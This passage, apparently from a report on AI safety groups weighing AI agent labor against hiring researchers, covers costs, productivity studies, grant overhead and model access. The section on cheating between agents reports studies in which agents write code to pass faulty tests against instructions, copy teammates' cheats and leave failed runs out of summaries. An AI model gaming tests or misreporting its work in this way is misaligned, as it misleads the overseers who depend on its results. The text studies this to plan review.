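Adding the reviewer's cost of $240,000 brings the total to $592,000, compared with $600,000 for 2.5 researchers. The reviewer no longer has time for other research, so the net gain is 1.5 FTE, or 2,400 hours at about $147 each. The $352,000 would have hired just under 1.5 people if spent on salaries instead.

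Beyond 16,000 agent-hours, more tokens need another reviewer. A group that buys them anyway gets work that nobody checks.

If cheaper tokens lower the price of an agent-hour to $4, the 16,000 agent-hours cost $64,000 instead of $352,000, and AI labor becomes much better value than another researcher working without it. But the reviewer's share of the total rises from 41% to 79%. A group that expanded its AI labor at that price would spend most of the new money on people to supervise it.

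### Prices at the frontier and behind it

The cost of a given level of AI ability is falling fast. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compared the cost of running models on science, math and programming tests from April 2024 to November 2025. For the models that offered the best value, the cost of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives the same rough range and an example in which the savings came from using fewer tokens. To get about 27% of the problems right on FrontierMath, a hard math benchmark, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about five million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, but the cost of reaching that score still fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch warns that the decline may slow, partly because very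 small models may never make good agents.

If *c* fell fivefold in a year, from $22 to $4.40, the cost of the replaced hour in the example would drop from $148 to about $78. Another fivefold fall would bring it to about $64. Most of the savings would come in the first year because review would still cost $60.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices halve in about 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and 1.55 years for the middle class, but found no steady decline for flagships. OpenAI's flagship in the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5, cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. According to OpenAI's *Flagship models*, GPT-6 Astra costs $10 and $50, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 and $40. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same prices as GPT-6.2 Astra, down from $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1.

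These list prices are a poor guide to an agent's bill because recently processed text is discounted. In the 100-step task described earlier, the model processes about five million tokens. If the model wrote half of the 100,000 tokens in the record, the task would cost about $42 on GPT-6.2 Astra at the full input price. OpenAI charges only $0.40 per million tokens for recently processed text, which brings the cost down to about $5. The same task costs almost $9 on GPT-6 Astra, so the bill fell by more than 40% between the two models, while the list price fell by 20%.

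Groups that can wait for results can pay even less. OpenAI takes 30% off GPT-6.2 Astra's token prices for background requests that it can take up to two hours to finish, and 40% off if it can take up to eight. Faster service from either company costs at least double.

### Why longer tasks can cost more per hour

The cost of work doesn't always fall with the price of tokens, because people give better models harder tasks. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the newest, most capable models on their benchmarks rose threefold to eighteenfold a year. Those models are larger and reason longer before they answer.

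*Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, uses a chart from METR to estimate what agents cost per hour of human work. Ord divided the cost of a task by the time it would take a person, so his figures are more comparable to the $88 compute cost in the example than to the $22 price of an agent-hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 per human hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 on two-hour tasks, which were near the limit of its ability. The $120 equals his figure for a human software engineer, but the model failed half of the two-hour tasks. If the group retried after each failure, the cost per success would double to $240 per human hour, before any review.

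Ord's dollar figures are probably too high. He notes that METR only estimated the prices of OpenAI's models, and that the true costs might be several times lower. The chart also shows the spending limit for each task, and an agent can finish many tasks for less. All the models in it are now more than a year old. Epoch AI adds that Ord looked only at models that were the best available at release, so he didn't capture how cheaply later models could do the same tasks.

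The two trends are compatible. A task that only the best model can do today may be expensive, but a year later another model may do it for a fraction of the price. Until then, a group can save money by using the best model only for tasks that need it. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 Luna, a budget model that came out 11 weeks later at a fifth of the price. Luna beat GPT-5.5 on nine of 23 benchmarks and lost on the other 14. On a test of finding information in very long documents, it scored 41.3%, against 81.5% for GPT-5.5. That is a serious weakness in an agent that has to keep track of a week of experiments, but it matters less for short coding jobs.

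### Higher pay favors AI labor

The $150 hourly rate in the formula comes to $240,000 a year for 1,600 hours. Because it is a rate of pay, it may leave out benefits, office space and management. Management belongs in *w* because people need supervision too. If a director counts the hours spent checking agents but not the weekly meeting with a new researcher, hiring will look cheaper than it is.

Pay varies widely between groups. An employee costs the invented nonprofit $200,000 a year, or $125 an hour, while at Resolution a salary of $346,000 plus 30% for other costs comes to about $281 an hour.

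| Full cost of a researcher | Cost of an hour replaced by agents | Lowest *q* at which AI labor wins |
|---|---:|---:|
| $125 an hour | $138 | 0.28 |
| $150 an hour | $148 | 0.25 |
| $281 an hour | $200 | 0.18 |

(These figures keep the $22 agent-hour and six minutes of review. The middle column also assumes that *q* is 0.25.)

Higher pay raises the cost of reviewing the AI's work, but it raises the cost of the hire by more. AI labor is therefore a better deal for a group that pays close to AI company salaries than for one that can recruit good people for less.

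At the invented nonprofit, the vacant post freed $150,000 over nine months, enough to buy about 6,800 agent-hours at $22 each. Those agent-hours replace about 1,700 hours of research but need about 680 hours of review, nearly 100 from each of the seven remaining researchers. The net gain is just over 1,000 hours, less than the 1,200 or so that the researcher who left would have worked, so on these assumptions the director should have filled the post.

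The answer changes at $4 per agent-hour, because the group could get the same 1,000 hours for about $27,000 and keep the rest of the $150,000. Spending the whole amount on agents wouldn't be sensible, because it would buy 37,500 agent-hours, which would take up the full time of more than three researchers.

### How much time do agents save?

Many studies of AI at work report how many hours' worth of human work people get done per hour of working with AI. If they spend that hour directing and checking agents, this ratio is *q* divided by *r*, or 2.5 in the example. Dividing *w* by the ratio gives the cost of review per replaced hour, $60.

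METR (2026) estimated this ratio for seven of its technical staff, using 5,305 records of their Claude Code sessions from January 2026. It used a model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have taken to do the successful work without AI, then divided that by the time each person had spent. The ratios ranged from about 1.5 to 13. At $150 an hour, review would cost $100 per replaced hour at the low end and about $12 at the high end. The person with the highest ratio averaged more than two main agents running at once, while everyone else averaged closer to one.

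METR treats these ratios as a soft upper limit on the real gain. Staff used the agent mainly where they expected it to help, and spent the rest of the day on other things. Someone who works four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings at normal speed is only 2.5 times as productive overall. The model's time estimates also tended to be higher than the staff's.

Some of the work that agents do would not have been worth an engineer's time. METR examined eight finished pieces of work by one employee, who would have skipped three and a half of them without AI. Those accounted for about 47% of the time the agent had supposedly saved. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) calls such extras "Cadillac tasks" and distinguishes three ways to measure a gain. If a researcher used to make two charts an hour by hand and now makes 20 an hour with an agent, the researcher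 is ten times as productive counting all the charts, but has saved less than an hour on the two the project needed. The gain in research value is between these two measures, and is close to the lower one if nobody looks at the other 18 charts.

A large saving on individual tasks can be very small overall if those tasks are a small share of the work. METR (2026) calculated that doing some work five times as fast might raise total output by only about 17% if that work is about a ninth of the whole. METR thinks even 17% is probably too high, because people shift toward the tasks where AI helps most.

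Experiments that assign tasks at random avoid some of these problems, but they have become hard to run. In one from early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. METR (2026) repeated the experiment starting in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time taken by 18% for programmers from the first study and by 4% for new participants, but both confidence intervals include zero.

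The true savings were probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and some people refused to take part. The experiment also used models from before 2026, and METR's later pilot found further savings from a newer model.

A more recent Epoch AI study looked at 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose code is public. In the second quarter of 2026, on about 8% of their working days, they produced code that would have taken an engineer more than 24 hours to write without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. These contributors are among the people best placed to use AI, and Epoch treats the estimates as an upper limit on time saved. The estimates suggest that *q* has risen a lot for programming, but they don't show how much it has risen for the rest of a safety group's work.

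Staff estimates of how much time AI saves are unreliable. METR (2026) reports that people in its early 2025 study overestimated the effect of AI on their time by 40 percentage points on average. A director who relies on such estimates could easily believe that *q* is double its true value, which is enough to change the answer in much of the table.

### How much review does the work need?

Review time is the least studied of the four numbers. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #2* lists the effort of checking AI output as one reason why time saved on tasks often fails to show up in a company's results. But the time-saving studies above don't measure review time separately. For its estimate from coding sessions, METR counted ten-minute periods in which the person typed something, so half an hour of silent reading might not count.

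Anthropic's August study allows a rough estimate of *r*. On deception, five agents tried 163 methods in at most 240 agent-hours. If a researcher spent ten minutes on each method, the review would take about 27 hours, so *r* would be at least 0.11. But a program had already scored every method, a shortcut that isn't available for open-ended work. A researcher who trusted the scores could review only the best five, for an hour each, which would bring *r* down to about 0.02.

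AI reviewers can do part of the job, which moves the cost from *r* to *c*. In the August study, one model checked each method's code before training, and another searched the agents' records for cheating afterward. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In two-thirds of these, the agent had resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a winning method. If cheating stays this rare, AI checks and a close look at the winning methods may be enough.

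### Cheating that spreads between agents

The rate may not stay that low when many agents work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave programming problems to more than 20,000 agents in 17 experiments. Each problem had one faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could act honestly, by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

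In one experiment by Vaid, 7% of the agents cheated when working alone. Agents in teams could see what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it, and 94% of those who saw a teammate's cheat accepted also cheated. Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, where each saw the work of six neighbors. In these networks, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

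Catching the first cheat didn't stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, and nearly all of the others appeared as rejected in the shared record. Of the 172 agents who saw one, 59 later cheated. A rejected cheat still contains working code that passes the test, which other agents can use.

This is a reason to expect *r* to rise with the number of agents. A reviewer who finds a cheat can discard one result if the agents work separately, but must also check every agent that saw the result if they share their work. If the extra checking raised review time from six minutes per agent-hour to nine, a replaced hour in the example would cost $178 instead of $148, and one reviewer could oversee only about 10,700 agent-hours. Undetected cheating also lowers *q*, because the group is counting work it can't use.

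Separating the agents completely could make them less effective. In the August study, agents without the shared forum closed 17.1% of the gap on sycophancy, compared with 23.3% for agents with it, though each figure comes from a single run. A milder precaution is to remove cheats from the shared record before other agents can read them. Warnings also help. In Vaid's teams, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was one cheater and no warning. That number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest agent and to 2 after two warnings. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat.

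A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate of GPT-5.6 Luna, the budget model, from 44% to 96%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time. A model with a lower token price can therefore cost more overall if its work needs more checking. The models might rank differently on other tasks, and Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

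The experiments probably exaggerate the danger for an ordinary research group. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every problem had a test that no honest solution could pass. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. Still, research code often contains faulty tests that nobody has noticed, so a group running dozens of agents on a shared codebase should look for them first.

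### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that research hours are interchangeable. That is reasonable for a coding job, but some of what a hire contributes has no equivalent in agent hours.

A researcher may start a line of work that nobody else in the group would have thought of. Given how agents did in open-ended projects, *q* may be close to zero for that part of the job, in which case AI labor would be a poor replacement at any price. Researchers also train their successors. A group that stops hiring beginners saves supervision time now, but in three years it may have nobody able to review the agents. The director has to judge these benefits separately and decide how much extra to pay for them.

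Including the cost of GPUs for experiments can favor either option. Adding one rented GPU per agent to the $4 price raises the cost of a replaced hour from $76 to $84. Adding eight raises it to $140, almost as much as the $150 for a hire. But the $150 leaves out the GPUs that human researchers use, which cost about $23 per researcher-hour in the invented nonprofit. A fair comparison includes GPU costs for both agents and researchers, or for neither.

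The formula also leaves out how easily a group can stop spending. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new project will turn out to be pointless after six months, and that the group would still pay a new hire until the end of the year. The expected waste is 20% of the $120,000 cost of those last six months, or $24,000, a tenth of the hire's annual cost. The group could therefore pay about 10% more for AI labor that it can cancel. This advantage would mostly disappear if the hire could move to another useful project.

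### A four-week trial

A group can't get *r* and *q* for its own work from published averages, but it can estimate them roughly with a small trial. METR's experience suggests not asking staff to work without AI during the trial. The budget decision doesn't require that, because the choice is between the AI tools staff already use and a larger AI budget.

Four researchers could run the trial in four weeks. Before it starts, each lists about 25 tasks that the group needs done, each taking between two hours and two days. For each task, they write what a finished result must contain and how long the task would take with their usual tools. They leave out tasks that nobody would pay a person to do, which excludes most of the Cadillac tasks.

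Each researcher then works for two weeks with the usual tools and two weeks with a much larger AI budget. A coin flip decides which comes first, and a random draw assigns the tasks to the two periods, so that people can't save the easiest ones for the agents. METR's programmers reported that they couldn't say how long a task took when they worked on something else while an agent was running. Comparing whole weeks also avoids this problem.

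A colleague who doesn't know which budget produced a result checks it against the written standard and accepts or rejects it. The colleague should see the code and experiment logs as well as the write-up, because agents' summaries have left out failed runs. Rejected work counts as zero hours.

Suppose the group's researchers work a total of 240 hours in each period. With the usual tools, they finish accepted tasks that the group had estimated at 240 hours. With the larger budget, the group spends an extra $6,000 on tokens and GPUs, and they finish accepted tasks estimated at 330 hours. The additional 90 hours of work cost about $67 each, well below $150. That figure already accounts for review time, because the researchers did the reviewing during the same 240 hours.

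The director can also calculate *r* from a log of the time spent directing, reading and correcting the agents' work. If the agents ran for 600 hours and needed 60 hours of attention, *r* is 0.1, and the director can estimate how many more agents the staff could handle. Including 20 hours of a colleague's time for grading, the trial costs about $9,000, less than two weeks' pay and overhead for two researchers.

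METR published the instructions it gave a model to estimate time savings from coding sessions. A group can run the same analysis on records of its past sessions as an inexpensive cross-check. In METR's test, the model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of human estimates. That is accurate enough to distinguish a small saving from a tenfold one, but not to settle a close decision.

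A trial with 100 tasks has a similar limit and will detect only large differences, since METR couldn't rule out a zero effect with more than 800. A cost of $67 per extra hour is a good reason to expand the AI budget for a quarter, and $300 is a good reason to hire. At $130 or $170, the director should base the decision on what the formula leaves out.

Two months later, someone should recheck a few randomly chosen accepted results from each period for mistakes that the first review missed. If the agent-assisted work has more of these mistakes, the group should lower its estimate of *q* before it signs a larger contract.

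## How does the choice differ for university groups?

The director of the invented nonprofit could move $150,000 from an empty post to AI labor without asking anyone outside the organization. A professor has less freedom, because the university employs the staff, admits the students and signs the grant agreements. The university usually pays most of the professor's salary, while grants pay for much of the rest of the group, including postdoctoral researchers' salaries, doctoral students' stipends and often the students' tuition. The university then adds overhead, a charge for shared costs such as buildings and administration.

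A doctorate commonly takes five years or more in the US, while many grants last two or three. A professor who admits a student is therefore counting on winning another grant, but can stop buying compute when a grant runs out.

Budget lines can also be rigid. Applicants to UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, must put each cost under a single heading and can't ask for contingency money, so they can't openly set money aside in case better agents come out halfway through the project.

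### American overhead favors servers over tokens

American universities negotiate an overhead rate with the federal government and apply it to only some of a grant's costs. The federal rulebook, eCFR's *Uniform Administrative Requirements, Cost Principles, and Audit Requirements for Federal Awards* (2024), applies the rate to wages, benefits, supplies, services and travel, but not to tuition remission, fellowships, rental costs or equipment. An item counts as equipment if it lasts more than a year and costs at least $10,000 or the university's own accounting threshold, whichever is lower.

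The rulebook's definition doesn't mention cloud computing or API use. Tokens fit best under services, so most universities probably charge overhead on them. Rented GPUs could count as either a service or a rental. A university can also make its own exceptions. For example, the University of Illinois waives overhead on cloud services and the campus cluster, according to *Modified Total Direct Costs (MTDC)*.

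Suppose a university charges grants 55% overhead on wages, including student stipends, but not on tuition. A student with a $45,000 stipend and $20,000 in tuition would then cost a grant $89,750 a year. The table shows how much compute the same money would buy.

| Use of $89,750 from a grant | Paid for the item itself | Overhead |
|---|---:|---:|
| One student for a year | $65,000 | $24,750 |
| API use, with overhead | $57,900 | $31,850 |
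| Cloud GPUs at a university that waives overhead | $89,750 | $0 |
| A GPU server | $89,750 | $0 |

A professor who gives up the student can buy $57,900 of tokens or $89,750 of hardware. This difference is a strong incentive to buy a server and run open models on it, even if a company's model would make a better agent. The equipment threshold can also make a lower-priced computer cost the grant more. At a university that uses the $10,000 limit, a $9,500 computer costs the grant $14,725, while a $12,000 computer costs $12,000.

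Private funders often set their own terms. If a foundation paid 10% overhead, the limit Foresight uses, on every direct cost, the student would cost $71,500 and the same money would buy $65,000 of tokens. Tokens would be a better deal relative to the student than they are under the federal rules, because overhead would also apply to tuition.

### Students are hard to undercut

A student who costs $89,750 a year and does 1,600 hours of research in that time costs about $56 an hour, compared with the $150 assumed earlier for a researcher. If an agent-hour costs $22 and takes six minutes to review, it would have to replace at least 0.49 hours of the student's work to be cheaper, or 0.71 hours if the university charges overhead on the whole $22. The threshold for the $150 researcher was about 0.25 hours.

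New students are slower than experienced researchers, which narrows the gap. If a student needs two hours to do or review what a professional could do in one, the thresholds drop to about 0.30 and 0.40 of a professional's hour. Students also spend time on courses and teaching, so 1,600 hours of research is a high estimate. Even after these corrections, AI labor has to be more productive to replace a student than to replace a well-paid nonprofit researcher. At $4 per agent-hour, AI labor would often be cheaper than either.

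Zhang (2026), in *White House Proposes Indirect Changes to Indirect Costs*, reports that a proposed White House rule would tell agencies to favor institutions with lower overhead rates and would stop federal grants from covering some costs they now cover. NAICU's *Proposed OMB Rules Would Have Wide-Ranging Effects on Federal Grantmaking* says the rule would leave negotiated overhead rates alone because Congress had already blocked an earlier plan for a 15% cap.

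Another part of the rule, on ending grants early, may matter more for the choice between students and compute. AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal by a biologists' association opposed to the rule, warns that agencies could end active grants when agency priorities change. Congress has barred the White House from finalizing the rule before December 12, 2026. If the rule takes effect, professors will have a reason to avoid five-year commitments to students and prefer spending they can cancel.

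### In Britain, overhead depends on the number of researchers

British universities instead calculate overhead by multiplying a fixed rate by the number of full-time equivalent researchers on a project, according to Imperial College London's *Introduction to Costing and Pricing*. A doctoral student counts as 0.2 of a researcher for general overhead and 0.5 for building costs (0.8 in a laboratory). Computing for a particular project is a direct cost and is not part of the count, so an AI agent adds no overhead, however much of the research it does.

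A department could resist a large token budget, even though tokens carry no overhead, because UKRI usually pays only 80% of a project's full cost. Suppose a postdoc costs £55,000 in pay and £60,000 in overhead. UKRI pays £92,000 of the £115,000 total, which covers the postdoc's pay and leaves £37,000 toward overhead. If the group instead bought £115,000 of tokens on the same terms, UKRI would still pay £92,000, but the university would owe the AI company the full amount in cash and have to find the other £23,000. The Alignment Project avoids this problem by covering all eligible costs.

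Students cost even less. Prospects' *Research Council funding* lists a minimum stipend outside London of £21,805 for 2026/27, plus £5,238 for fees, a total of £27,043. Over Imperial's standard working year of 1,650 hours, that is about £16 an hour before overhead. At an assumed $1.30 to the pound, an hour of a student's time costs about as much as one agent-hour in Anthropic's April study.

A British professor often can't spend that student's funding on tokens anyway. UKRI funds universities' doctoral places separately from its research grants. Its *Guidance for training grant holders* allows some universities to change the number of places and to pay for specialist equipment that a student needs. But the university holds the training grant, so the professor can't simply cancel a place and spend the money on agents.

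### How much computing can academics use?

Academic groups have had little computing power of their own. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Four GPUs running all year provide about 35,000 GPU-hours, worth $70,000 at $2 an hour, which is enough for many experiments on small models. The survey did not cover access to agents, which were much less useful in 2024.

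More computing doesn't guarantee better research. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that citations correlated only modestly with the number of GPUs and more strongly with total computing power. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) draws that conclusion from 13,921 papers on language processing. Only 38.5% of those papers reported both the type and number of GPUs, and citations are a rough measure of value, so neither study shows how much another GPU would help a safety group.

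Researchers who need more can apply for public computing. The main American program for AI is the National AI Research Resource, or NAIRR, which combines computing and other tools from government, universities and companies. Its pilot began in January 2024 and reached about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million over five years for a center to run a permanent version. This money pays for operations and coordination and can't go to research or new infrastructure (GrantExec, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*), so the award makes the program more secure but doesn't add GPUs.

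ACCESS, an older American program whose current funding ends in 2027, allocates time on shared research computers. Allen and Taufer report that from 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities were about 71% of the users of these national resources and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. A safety researcher at a smaller college may therefore need help applying for computing time as much as a larger national supply of it.

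For Britain's AI Research Resource, UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours per project, and a group that has nearly used up its hours can request 50% more. UKRI reviews applications lightly and uses partly random selection to allocate limited capacity. Successful applicants should have access about a month after applying, and then have three months to use the hours. Spread evenly over that period, 10,000 hours equals between four and five GPUs running day and night, so a grant roughly doubles what the typical researcher in the 2024 survey had.

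Three months is short for academic work. In the 2025 study of foundation model research, the median project took 123 days and had four contributors. A group with its code ready can use the hours well, but a student still learning to run experiments might waste many of them.

Larger British allocations exist, but university groups can't count on them. One UK government call offered 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours per project. The government's *AI Research Resource* now lists two standing routes, and the second is for small and medium-sized organizations. The government's *Cloud access call* offered credits of up to £400,000, but it was also for smaller businesses and accepted applications for only one week in July 2026.

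Public GPU-hours help much more with experiments than with AI labor. Ten teams of five agents, with each agent using one GPU for 48 hours as in Anthropic's August study, would need at most 2,400 GPU-hours, well within the British limit. They would also need up to $9,600 of API use, and the British program provides no cash. A university group could run an open model as its agent on the public GPUs, but that would leave fewer hours for experiments.

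### Permission to use free AI

University rules can delay access to AI products even when a company gives it away through a program for researchers. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) describes a professor who received 25 seats for a research team. The university required staff to contact its technology office before acquiring even free AI products. The professor asked whether students could use the seats with public data, and 18 days later had received only an automated ticket.

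This is one case, and Lavinda was the professor, so it can't show how common such delays are. It does suggest a problem that a small nonprofit can mostly avoid. If credits expire after six months and approval takes two, the group loses a third of the time it had to use them. A professor can reduce the risk by asking for approval before applying.

### Compute for safety labs at Berkeley

Some funders buy computing specifically for university safety research. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, has let outside researchers use its own computing cluster. Open Philanthropy has used separate grants to pay for people and compute in the lab of Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley.

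Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* records a grant of $1,111,000 over three years, which let Steinhardt fund students. Open Philanthropy later granted Hofvarpnir Studios $1,443,540 over three years to build and maintain a cluster for Steinhardt's lab, which researchers at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) would also use. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* records a May 2025 grant of $2,587,634 over three years for the lab to buy compute.

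The 2025 grant comes to about $863,000 a year. At $2 per GPU-hour with no overhead, that would keep about 49 GPUs running all year, compared with four for the typical researcher in the 2024 survey. Or it would pay for between nine and ten students at the assumed cost of $89,750 each. The lab may have had other money for students and needed computing for their work, so the larger compute grant doesn't show that the funder now prefers GPUs to students.

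Clusters also need staff. Open Philanthropy gave $1,126,160 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports university researchers, for a CHAI cluster, more compute and a part-time system administrator. Without an administrator, a student often ends up maintaining the machines. Open Philanthropy also gave the nonprofit $500,000 over two years to cover CHAI interns' stipends, software and compute. Funding all three in one grant makes it easier to give new researchers the computing they need.

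### What is a trained researcher worth?

University groups also train researchers whom other groups then hire, which was part of the case for funding CHAI. When Open Philanthropy gave $5,555,550 to help start the center, it expected the grant to establish AI safety as an academic field and make it easier for people to learn about and enter it. Its later grant of $11,955,246 was meant to expand both research and "student training."

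A project budget doesn't include this benefit. In the budget, a student's stipend is a cost and the paper is the product, so an agent that writes an equally good paper for less money looks like a saving. A professor who uses the agent keeps the saving, but the loss falls on the nonprofits that would have hired the student.

Training students could be a good investment even if agents were much cheaper. At $89,750 a year, a student costs about $450,000 over five years. If agents could do the same research for $250,000, the group would pay about $200,000 extra per student. If half of those students went on to work in AI safety, that would be about $400,000 for each researcher who joined the field, which is less than the roughly $450,000 a year that a researcher might cost Resolution. Training would be worth less if many of those students would have entered the field anyway.

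The main objection is that students may finish too late. A student who starts in 2027 will finish around 2032. A funder who expects the most important safety work to happen before then should value the degree less and the student's work during it more. But if the funder is wrong about the timing, the field could be left without enough experienced people to direct agents. University training also matters more because Resolution has decided not to hire beginners who need substantial mentorship, so someone else has to train the people it will want to hire later.

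A university group can also hire students and buy AI labor for them to use. A student who no longer spends three weeks fixing code could finish several experiments in the time one used to take, and might publish more as a result. METR's pilot with Claude Fable 5 makes this speedup plausible, but didn't measure what participants learned.

Students could also learn less when the work goes faster. Expert reviewers caught weak reasoning in the agents' papers for Kirgis and colleagues. A first-year student might miss such reasoning and learn to reason the same way. Many students have learned to judge experiments by running them and finding out why they failed, which is the work that agents now do best.

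How a group uses agents probably matters more than whether it uses them. A professor could ask new students to design and analyze their first experiments themselves, then give them a larger AI budget once they can find the flaws in an agent's draft. Funders could help by paying for training separately, as UKRI does with its doctoral places. In a single American project grant, students and tokens are paid for from the same budget, and only the research counts as a result.

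## Can outside groups buy the AI models they would need?

A professor who buys tokens instead of admitting a student, or a director who pays for AI agents instead of filling a post, needs a company willing to sell to them. A few companies own the strongest models and decide who can use them, for what purpose and at what price.

In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra described two ways an outside group could lose access to the best AI models. One company might get so far ahead that it kept its best model for its own use and sold a weaker one, just good enough to beat its competitors' products. Or it might sell its best model at a price few outsiders could pay. This could happen when computing power is scarce, because selling some of it leaves the company less for training its next model, and the company may value that training very highly.

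She bet that the market would stay fairly open at first. She expected the leading companies to be within about a month of each other, and she thought a company that withheld its best model would lose revenue its investors wanted. She was much less sure about what would happen once AI did most of the work of improving AI. If two companies both grow 5% a month, the leader's relative advantage stays the same, but if growth speeds up as a company's AI improves, the leader pulls further ahead every month.

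### What shares and GPUs can't buy

Cotra suggests that a funder protect itself against a rise in the price of compute by owning assets that would rise in value with it. The simplest are shares in Nvidia, the main maker of GPUs, or in other public companies that profit from AI. Suppose a funder sets aside $10 million for compute and the price then triples. Cash would buy only a third as much compute as planned. Shares that also tripled would buy the full amount, and shares that doubled would buy two-thirds. This protection is imperfect, because a new competitor or an export ban could lower Nvidia's share price while the cost of renting its chips went up.

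Owning GPUs is a closer match. The funder would rent them to businesses, then take them back when AI labor became valuable enough. At $2 an hour each, 100 GPUs rented around the clock would bring in about $1.75 million a year, before electricity, hosting and repairs. But chips age, and the funder would need rental contracts that it could end quickly.

Neither hedge gives a funder permission to run the newest model. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their best models but don't give customers the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. As Cotra acknowledges, a funder with 10,000 GPUs would need a deal with one of these companies to run its latest model on them. A company that had stopped selling the model would have little reason to agree, and the risk that the weights could be stolen would be a reason to refuse. Shares don't solve this problem because extra money can't buy access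 to a model that isn't for sale.

A large funder could try to negotiate early, perhaps by paying in advance for a fixed amount of use of every future model. Even such a deal would not have guaranteed access in June 2026, when the US government intervened.

### Three days out of 85

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to sell it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners that could use it to secure their systems, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in credits. After that, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

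Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that other organizations lobbied Anthropic for access for two months, and that Anthropic had recently expanded access to more than 200 companies and governments.

The public got a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on June 9, with safeguards that limit what it will do in risky areas such as hacking. Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including those in the US and those employed by Anthropic, from Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic had to turn off both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). On June 30, Anthropic announced in a notice quoted by Willison that the government had lifted the controls and that access would begin to return the next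 day. From April 7 to July 1, a group without special access could therefore use a model of this class on about three of 85 days.

Most safety groups probably lost little, because Anthropic's other models kept working and its competitors were still selling theirs. The outage would have been harder on a group that had replaced staff with agents and built its projects around Fable 5. Without warning, it would have had to use a weaker model or another company's for 19 days.

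The rule about foreign nationals is a particular problem for AI safety because its researchers work in several countries. Resolution, for example, has people in London, Melbourne and Berkeley. If the government had allowed Anthropic to serve only Americans, a single research team could have had access to the model in one office but not in another.

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was delayed too. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI's announcement that, at the government's request, it would release the model first to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI told the government who the partners were. The administration's approval of a broad launch became public on July 8, 12 days after the preview began. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, calls this a licensing system,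 although the president's June order on AI disclaims any licensing requirement. The companies' own statements confirm both restrictions.

The administration reportedly finished its framework for such releases in August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers. Without seeing it, a safety group that wants early access can't prepare to meet its conditions.

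### Stronger models inside the companies

Companies also keep some models to themselves. In August, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding, agent work and producing data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that it was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks, but by less than Mythos had improved on Opus 4.6. Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release. At that point, insiders seemed to have modestly better models than outsiders could use.

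By November the gap between the companies' internal models and those on sale looked larger. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who described models at both companies that were far more powerful than anything on sale. Many employees no longer believed that these models could be released safely, and people inside and outside the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The sources are anonymous, and a reputation for secret breakthroughs can help an AI company, but some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

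Cotra's bet has partly held up. Both companies released stronger models in November, and prices have fallen. Anthropic lists *Claude Mythos 5.2* at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview. The steep price rise she worried about has not happened for tokens, although a future shortage could still cause one.

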